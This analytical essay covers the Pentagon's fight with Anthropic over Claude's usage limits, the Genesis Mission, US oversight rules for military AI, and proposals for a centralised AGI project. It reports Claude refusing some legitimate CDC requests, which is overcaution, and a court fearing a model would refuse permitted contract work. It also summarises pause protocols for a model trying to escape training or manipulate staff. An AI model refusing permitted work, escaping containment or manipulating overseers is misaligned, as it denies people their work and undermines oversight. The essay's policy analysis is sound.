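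At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and on the 27th President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. OpenAI signed its contract for classified networks the same day.

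A supply chain risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might expose it to spying or sabotage. Officials have normally used it against companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The blog Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement instead.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. It did much better in California, where Judge Rita Lin provisionally ruled for it on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. On 27 August, she ruled for it on nearly all its claims.

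Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after taking two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Officials first argued that Anthropic could get into Claude through a back door after delivery, but later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin also doubted that officials truly feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had considered treating Anthropic as essential to national security, and the Pentagon kept negotiating with the company afterwards. She did not question the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier.

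The appeals court in Washington, D.C., which considered the second law, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation during the case because it was reluctant to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI supplier during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

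Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a copy of an ABC News story. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, says she argued that Anthropic did fit the legal definition. This is probably a mistake, since that argument would support the majority.

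Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, while the appeals court stressed that the company builds restrictions into Claude. The two courts were partly describing different things. Anthropic cannot switch off a model on a classified network, but the training it does beforehand affects which requests the model will refuse. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. The episode supports the Pentagon's concern that a model may refuse legitimate work, but not a suspicion of sabotage.

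Both rulings stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in defence work, but the September ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He bases his forecast on three earlier cases since 2018, which is a small sample.

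On the same day, Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reposts an account of the interview, quotes him complaining that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two that Lin found Anthropic had insisted on keeping.

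### Can a supplier restrain a secret customer?

Anthropic could refuse to sign a contract with the Pentagon, but it could not check whether the Pentagon was complying with one it had signed. Lin found that the company could not directly see how the military used Claude. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores. If an officer had used the model to search Americans' data, the company might have learned of it only from a leak. The telegraph companies in SHAMROCK were in a similar position.

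The refusal may have delayed the Pentagon but didn't stop it from obtaining AI on its own terms, because it had eight other suppliers. On 10 September 2026 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He added that troops preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT, though he was one of the main parties to the dispute and had reason to say so. OpenAI says that it secured its own limits on autonomous killing and on spying on Americans, but The Intercept reads the deal as allowing any use that the government considers legal.

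Anthropic says that being blacklisted for its refusal cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It could bear the loss, and the market valued it at almost $2 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November. A small contractor in the same position might not survive, which could deter other suppliers from refusing.

Even so, the refusal made the argument public within months, whereas the telegraph companies' cooperation with SHAMROCK stayed secret for thirty years. The lawsuits put emails, draft terms and the government's reasons into a court record. A supplier seems more useful for revealing a disagreement than for enforcing a limit.

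There is also a fair objection to giving suppliers more power. Voters did not choose Amodei, and Khlaaf, a critic of the Pentagon's plans, worries about companies making decisions in war that are a state's responsibility. But allowing "all lawful uses" limits the Pentagon only as far as the law does. Warren points out that no statute forbids lethal autonomous weapons and that the Pentagon buys large commercial datasets of Americans' personal information. Congress could write Anthropic's two limits into law, which would bind every supplier and the Pentagon itself.

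### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's main AI programme, the Genesis Mission, is much more open. In the executive order that launched it in November 2025, Trump compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The department is building a platform to give researchers access to its supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools. In December 2025 it announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

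The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (July 2026) describes 278 projects that the Energy Department had selected and contributions from more than 15 agencies. The Manhattan Project cost roughly $40 billion in today's money, so Genesis is several times smaller. It is also far less secret, since the White House has publicised its budget and goals.

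Part of the work is nevertheless secret. Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counts seven challenges on nuclear weapons and national security among the first 26 that the department published. Some are defensive, such as tracing radioactive material to its source. Others concern the arsenal:

- AI would search decades of records from weapons tests and classified experiments, some of them handwritten or on film.
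- An automated system would help to schedule and steer experiments, such as those at Los Alamos in which X-ray machines film imploding mock materials.
- At hazardous plants, AI would help with safety planning, with the aim of "streamlining production".
- AI would speed up the handover from the people who design weapons to those who make them.

The White House announcement in July lists 18 new challenges, and three of them concern nuclear weapons or the tracing of nuclear material. One of the three aims to shorten the design, testing and certification of weapon components. The announcement does not divide the $5 billion between weapons and open science, and it would be hard to do so. Bahrad Sokhansanj, who once worked at Lawrence Livermore, told Scientific American that much of the science is useful for both. A particle accelerator, for instance, can also help show how particles behave inside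 a weapon. He also worries that faster biological research could produce dangerous results, and suggests spending some of the money on countermeasures and cybersecurity.

None of these plans would let AI launch a weapon. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, sees the work as a continuation of the laboratories' long use of computers, but warns against treating AI as "an oracle". His warning matters particularly for warheads, because scientists can check an AI system's predictions only against old tests and partial experiments, not against a new explosion.

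### The rules on use

Many of the rules on military AI are executive branch instructions that a president or defence secretary can change without Congress. President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 came with a framework that prohibited some uses of AI, such as removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required agencies to inventory high-impact uses every year. In January 2025 Trump revoked the broader order that had led to the memorandum and told officials to review the policies that followed from that order. In an order a year later, Hegseth asked suppliers to allow any lawful use. The main rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. It requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate".

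Congress has added several reporting requirements through its yearly defence authorisation acts. The act for fiscal year 2026 also created a Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. The table lists the main reports. In the table, "defence committees" means the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses.

| Subject | Report | Who receives it | What it leaves out |
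|---|---|---|---|
| New special access programmes | Notice, then a 30-day wait | Defence committees | Classified AI work outside such programmes |
| Autonomous weapons | Approvals, yearly until 2029; changes to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days | Defence committees | AI that suggests targets to a person |
| Advanced AI and AGI | The steering committee's findings, by 31 January 2027 | Defence committees | Regular reports after that |
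| Cyber incidents at contractors | Within 72 hours | The Pentagon | Misuse or mistakes that are not cyber incidents |
| Genesis Mission | Yearly progress report | The President | Automatic notice to Congress |

The 72-hour reporting rule comes from a standard clause in defence contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026). The clause covers certain incidents affecting a contractor's systems or protected defence information. A model that wrongly identified a house as a military target would not trigger it if nobody had broken into a system. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that a Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report incidents.

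None of the reports in the table would regularly show Congress which uses the Pentagon's AI contracts permit, which secret data the Pentagon uses for training, or how many times a model's advice was wrong. The surveillance court that Congress created in 1978 does not provide this oversight, because it deals with interception and not with commercial data that an agency buys. Inspectors general and committees can ask about all of this, and insiders, who have gained some legal protection since Trailblazer, could tell them what to ask for.

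### The House amendment on AGI

In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan proposed adding a programme on AGI to the defence authorisation bill for 2027. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would have the Pentagon's AI office define levels of AGI, rehearse crises in war games and plan how to respond to them. The office would also study how to keep the most dangerous systems from adversaries, possibly borrowing from the rules on Restricted Data, and assess the value of a centralised AGI project run by the Pentagon.

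The amendment's reporting duties are stronger than most of those in the table. The Secretary of Defense would have to report to the two armed services committees within 180 days, again within another 180 days, and then every year. The AI office would have to set measurable targets and explain any it missed. The reports would cover the office's performance, the implications of AGI and, in a classified annex, China's military AI. But like the law that followed the B-2, the amendment deals more with progress than with use. The reports would not have to explain how the Pentagon was using its own models or what limits it had accepted, and the amendment gives auditors no new role.

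The amendment is not law. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* reports that the House passed its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, but senators failed to bring their own version to a vote. One analyst expected the final bill to slip to early 2027. Even if the House bill included Harrigan's text, the two chambers would have to agree on it, and Democrats will control both by then.

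## Proposals for a single government AI project and the dispute over the nuclear analogy

Pat Harrigan's amendment would have the Pentagon assess the value of a centralised AGI project, a single government-controlled programme to develop the country's most advanced AI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

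The commission's sentence does not mention secrecy or oversight. Taken literally, it recommends a project whose purpose only a few members of Congress would know. But the commission may have meant only a large and urgent effort, which is how most people use the phrase.

### Two fuller accounts

Harris and Harris (2025), of the firm Gladstone AI, make a much more detailed case for security in *America's Superintelligence Project*. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at every task. Over a year, they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces soldiers. They concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies.

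They also worry about sabotage. In November 2024 they toured a data centre worth about $2 billion with former special forces soldiers, one of whom thought an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The centre's head of security said repairs would take at least six months. Many of the parts in such buildings come from China, and one Taiwanese company makes 70% of the small controller chips that monitor servers and keep working even when the servers are off.

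Readers cannot check much of this, because most of the witnesses are anonymous and the published version is heavily redacted. Harris and Harris also cite public cases, including those of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms and hackers who sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff. These cases show that the threat is real, but they don't prove that every company has spies inside it.

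Harris and Harris accept that a perfectly secure project would still be dangerous, because it would leave a handful of people in charge of an extremely powerful technology. They want checks from the first day, with the nuclear chain of command as a guide. Overseers would talk directly to researchers rather than rely on managers. Staff would have legal protection and a duty to report problems, and someone would have the power to halt development. Harris and Harris leave the hardest questions open, including how many people must approve a major decision and which decisions count as major. They admit that security requires the controlling group to stay small and that checks slow the work down.

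Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a "US National Project" in order to argue against it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to build the means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. In their scenario the US government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to control AI development worldwide. They rate this and three alternatives for four kinds of risk:

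| Scenario | People lose control of AI | Misuse | War between great powers | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of companies, roughly as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Countries build the means to halt AI, then halt it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

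These ratings are the authors' judgements and depend on the belief that superintelligence would probably escape human control if anyone built it soon. The authors think replacing today's arrangement with a national project would reduce misuse, because fewer people could obtain dangerous models, but would increase the risks of war and of a lasting bad regime. They list "authoritarian power grabs" among the failures such a project would have to avoid. They ask how the project's leaders would recognise that their strategy had become too dangerous, but do not design a system of oversight.

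### Seven safety features

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven features intended to make a centralised government AI project safer if one goes ahead, but takes no position on whether there should be one. Hastings-Woodhouse developed the features partly from semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Interviews can collect ideas but cannot show whether they would work, and specialists in one small field may share blind spots. Her evidence for each feature comes mainly from nuclear regulation, aviation and other parts of government.

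Information escalation would bring bad news to the project's leaders quickly. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability, and each time the project's effective compute grew by a set multiple. Effective compute is the computing used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. For their own safety tests, OpenAI had already chosen a multiple of 2, Anthropic 4 and Google DeepMind 6. If effective compute grew to 16 times its starting level, a multiple of 2 would trigger four reports, a multiple of 4 two, and a multiple of 6 one.

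For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse would copy CRITIC, a government alert system that dates from 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, which is good evidence that a government can speed up urgent messages. The evidence is weaker for her other channel, through which staff could challenge a decision. She bases it on a Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure in which a three-person panel hears technical objections, and she would let a representative speak for an employee who wanted to stay anonymous. She acknowledges that fear of retaliation has often kept people from using existing channels. During the Manhattan Project, security officers accused Joseph Rotblat of planning to spy when he asked to leave Los Alamos.

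Her pause protocols would let even junior staff stop a training run. If an engineer notices a model trying to break out of its training environment, the engineer tells a designated contact, who halts the run immediately. This contact has had no dealings with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people. Within the hour, the engineer sends a written justification to the project's auditors and risk assessors. If they find the threat credible, the matter goes to senior officials, and the project's board eventually decides whether to resume. The President could also order a halt.

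Toyota lets any worker on a production line stop it by pulling a cord, and airlines train junior crew to challenge their captains. These examples suggest that an organisation can trust junior people with such a power and still function. But the managers of an AGI project would have a much stronger reason to discourage people from using it, because a long pause could lose the project its lead over China, whereas Toyota loses some output when a line stops.

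The protocols also include planned stops, where the technical team would have to convince the board that it was safe to start training, move to later stages of training, use the model inside the project, or give it access to new systems or data. Each time, the team would present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. American nuclear regulators already expect reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Reactor engineers can estimate this from records of how often pumps and valves fail, but AI researchers have nothing comparable. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a much more advanced model, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

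The board is the most important of the seven features, because it could say no. Congress would give a group of civilian technical experts binding authority over the training of larger models and over certain uses of models within the project. Irreversible decisions would need more than a simple majority. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this board with the Interim Committee of 1945, whose scientific panel could only advise. Two existing bodies come closer:

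- The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has up to five expert members, with no more than three from one party. The Energy Department must let them into its nuclear weapons sites and answer their recommendations, but need not follow them.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members, who make binding rules for nuclear power plants.

These precedents show that Congress can create an expert body and even give it binding power. But neither of these bodies has had to stop a weapon that the President considered urgent. When the Atomic Energy Commission's advisers opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, Truman overruled them, as the law allowed. A board with a legal veto would have more power, though a president could still choose its members or ask Congress to abolish it.

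Choosing the board's members would be contentious. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Those who had heard of them tended to see more danger. She reasonably wants members who know the subject, but the survey suggests that they would be more worried than AI experts chosen at random, and opponents could easily say the board had been rigged.

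Hastings-Woodhouse would confine the board, as far as possible, to technical safety, partly to limit its power. The board could decide whether a model was safe to run, but others would decide whether the government should use it for surveillance or sabotage. Although she concedes that the two questions cannot be fully separated, the board would be better placed to prevent an accident than another surveillance programme like SHAMROCK.

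She thinks the Pentagon's inspector general and the GAO could audit the project but would probably lack the expertise to test its safety methods. She suggests a special inspector general, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, with a specialist staff. The Trailblazer audit supports her case for inspectors from outside a programme's management, though it also shows that the public may wait years for a censored copy of their findings.

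A separate risk team would estimate the chance of disaster at each checkpoint, and others would decide whether to accept it. The argument for this separation goes back to a 1983 report by the National Research Council, which warned that people who manage a risk may distort their estimates of it. That report did not recommend separate staffs, because they might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends them because she thinks the stakes are higher with AI. Separate staffs would remove one source of bias, but AI experts disagree so widely about the chance of catastrophe that the team's estimates would mean little at first.

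The remaining three features are only partly about oversight. A geopolitics division would track rivals' progress and plan for crises, including the theft of a model and an attempted coup by people inside the project. It would be independent of the teams building AGI, so that those teams could not exaggerate a foreign threat to justify going faster. General Groves's control of intelligence on the German bomb is a good argument for that rule. A verification project, perhaps at a national laboratory, would develop ways to check that countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI. It could work outside the core project with less secrecy, and even with rivals, as American and Soviet scientists did in 1988 to test ways of measuring underground nuclear explosions.

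The seventh feature, an automated research plan, would limit how much AI systems could speed up the project's work. If they made research 30 times as fast, a team of ten reviewers would have to grow to 300 to give each result the same attention. The board would therefore have to approve limits on the speed of research and on what the systems could do without human involvement.

### For and against centralising

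Protection against theft is the most practical reason for a single project. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a study by the research organisation RAND that found companies may be unable to protect their models' weights from determined governments without their own government's help. But the government can help without taking over. Harris and Harris say that officials could start on their recommendations without a national project, for example by having former special forces soldiers test the designs of new data centres and by finding American suppliers for critical parts. Central control does not guarantee protection either, since Soviet spies stole the bomb's design from a guarded government laboratory. A single project would have fewer entrances to guard, but a thief who got through one could reach the country's best work.

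Another reason to centralise is that companies racing one another may cut corners. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful company was getting ahead. A single project has an advantage here because it could set one threshold for pausing, with no domestic rival to ignore it. A foreign rival could still ignore the threshold, though, and a government project might make that rival hurry.

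Harris and Harris concede that the project's electricity use would be impossible to hide, as everyone they asked agreed, so China would know about it, speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American effort. They reply that China is already doing all it can, and cite an announced investment in AI of one trillion yuan, about $137 billion at market exchange rates or $275 billion after they adjust for lower prices in China. Either sum is far less than American companies planned to invest in 2026 alone, so China could probably do much more if it felt threatened.

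The early history of atomic diplomacy also suggests that rivals would react badly. After the war, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which countries would hand dangerous nuclear work to an international body. Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Harris and Harris openly hope for a "decisive – possibly permanent – advantage" over America's adversaries, so China would easily see the same aim in their proposal.

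Supporters of public authority object to private companies making such large decisions at all. Daalder, in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, asks why the government lets companies develop something that Anthropic's chief executive compares to nuclear material. Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the state to take over these companies. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from November 2026 in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. President Trump has spoken warmly of a partnership between the government and the AI companies, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, describes him as agreeing with Senator Bernie Sanders on partial public ownership.

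Public ownership would not by itself give the public control. The government could hold shares in an AI company and collect dividends without Congress learning how officials used the company's models. Gibbons compares company heads, who can release a powerful model on their own authority, with the President, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. Most Americans are uncomfortable with that presidential power, according to polls she cites, and some members of Congress want to limit it. A centralised project could move decisions from several unelected executives to one elected president, but this would be an improvement only if other people could restrain the president.

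Harris and Harris imagine an official on a four-year appointment who happens to oversee the project and ends up with more power than any leader in history. In *Locked Down*, Leicht thinks that governments will tighten their hold on AI whatever critics say, but fears that control will go to intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He wants security measures that distribute some power instead of only concentrating it. Hastings-Woodhouse replies that a few large companies already hold this kind of power. They do, but they can compete with the government's preferred supplier, refuse the government's terms and take it to court, as Anthropic did. The manager of a government project could resign, but could not realistically sue the Pentagon over its contract terms.

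Centralising could also reduce outside scrutiny. Researchers without security clearance can now test commercial models and publish what they find, but if the best models were in a secret project, only cleared people could test them. Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* that every technological revolution eventually leads people to demand central management or state ownership, always in the name of safety, security, jobs or shared wealth. That pattern is a reason for suspicion, but it cannot settle the question for AI, because governments kept control of nuclear weapons and few people think they should have sold them.

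Harris and Harris answer that the companies are not very open either. They say some companies use policy staff to filter what officials hear and forbid researchers to speak to the government directly. If so, officials should get direct access to those researchers, but they could arrange that by law or contract and leave the companies independent. They could arrange most security improvements the same way. The case for closer government supervision is therefore stronger than the case for a single government project.

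### What the companies spend

Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year, which is 18 times the Manhattan Project's total of roughly $40 billion in today's money. The comparison is rough because the companies' figure includes equipment that has little to do with frontier models, and $40 billion understates the burden on the much smaller economy of the 1940s. Even so, the government would be joining an industry that already spends far more than the Army did.

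The Army could hide its spending in a huge war budget because it was the bomb's only customer and built most of the plants from scratch. Matching a tenth of the four companies' investment would cost a government about $72 billion a year, far more than the $5 billion Genesis Mission. Congress would have to vote for that spending, and the public would probably notice. Buying the companies would cost even more, since Anthropic's stock market value alone was about 50 times the cost of the bomb project.

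The government might be able to do this more cheaply through the Defense Production Act, which Hastings-Woodhouse explains lets the President compel companies to accept contracts for national defence and control the distribution of essential materials and services. By claiming most of the country's advanced computing, officials might in effect stop companies from training frontier models outside the project, without formally nationalising them. She notes that people disagree about whether this would work, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. The government would still have to pay, but it could start with chips and buildings that the companies had already bought. The appropriations committees would then have less new spending to question, even though the project might be enormous.

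### How far the nuclear comparison holds

People called for new Manhattan Projects long before the current debate about AI. In 2013 Wellerstein found calls for one on cancer, solar power and even nutritional supplements, and showed that the phrase became common only after the Soviet Union fell. He objected that such calls leave out the original's most important feature, its secrecy. They are also contradictory, because nobody campaigned in public for an American atomic bomb, and the project's security staff would have silenced anyone who tried.

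Wellerstein thinks secrecy also hurt planning, because so few people could think about what would come after the war. The United States finished the war without a coherent policy on atomic energy at home or abroad, and some of its early policies relied on the mistaken belief that it could keep its monopoly for a long time. Wellerstein would accept another Manhattan Project only against a threat as grave as the feared Nazi bomb. Supporters of an AGI project believe they face such a threat. But the fear of a Nazi bomb turned out to be mistaken, so good intelligence about China's progress is essential before anyone uses a similar fear to justify a project.

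A public campaign has already revealed the purpose of any American AGI project, and the project's power supply would reveal its existence. Officials could still hide its methods, its results and how they used them. An AGI project would therefore be more like the National Security Agency, which Congress knew existed, than the wartime bomb project.

Hatz reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI, and defends the comparison against critics who say the two technologies are too different. She finds that it can be useful, though not as a model to copy. Researchers can use it to describe rivalry and deterrence, to recognise the risk of failures such as the Baruch Plan, and to discuss ambitious ideas more easily. Scholars disagree about secrecy in particular. Zaidi and Dafoe, whom she cites, argue that it can harm an organisation's own deliberations and destroy the trust that countries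 need to cooperate. She also repeats a warning that nuclear weapons are a single case, so nobody can tell how events would have gone under different rules.

These uses of the nuclear analogy are much more modest than the commission's. A historian can learn from the Baruch Plan without believing that AI resembles uranium, but a government that builds a new Manhattan Project is relying on the old methods to work again. Three differences make it doubtful that they will.

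The first is ownership. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the bomb project the polar opposite of AI development because the government started and ran it. Private companies own the leading AI models and employ the people who understand them. Officials would have to persuade those people to join a secret project, and might not be able to give security clearances to all of them. Harris and Harris say a large share of leading researchers at American companies are Chinese nationals. Excluding them would reduce one risk of spying, but it would slow the work and might send some of them to a rival.

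AI is also in public use. Hiroshima revealed that a bomb was possible, but every government already knows what commercial AI models can do and can guess that larger ones will do more, so a secret project would surprise them much less. Public use also gives outsiders some evidence about the risks. Gibbons notes that a nuclear launch does its harm directly, while a released model can do harm later, through people who misuse it. Codes and double signatures can control a launch because it is one decision at one moment. They would suit a secret model on a guarded government network, but could do little to control a product that millions of people already use. Harris and Harris observe that even on a guarded network, AI would be harder to control than a missile, because a missile crew has only a few possible actions, while a user can ask a model for almost anything.

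Finally, a thief can copy a model's weights because they are a file, whereas a stolen bomb design was useless without plutonium. A hypothetical two-terabyte model would take about four and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Dnes.bg's *Късметът може да изчезне*, a Bulgarian summary of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, makes the same contrast between bomb materials, which inspectors can track, and models, which people can copy, move and adapt.

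Because models can be copied, theft is more damaging. This strengthens the case for guarding the weights closely but weakens the hope that secrecy will provide a long lead. The Soviet Union needed four years to build a bomb after its spies obtained the design, but a country that stole a finished model could start using it almost at once if it had enough chips. Some scholars in Hatz's review therefore propose that governments control advanced chips as they control uranium. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation, and controlling them does little to restrict a model whose weights are already public.

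Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian summary of the same essay, adds that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. AI incidents so far have been remote from most people's lives and have not caused large-scale damage. After Hiroshima, Americans could see what the secret project had made, and within a year Congress passed a law to control it. A classified AI system that read messages or broke into foreign networks might never produce such a moment, because it would be most useful while outsiders did not know it was operating.
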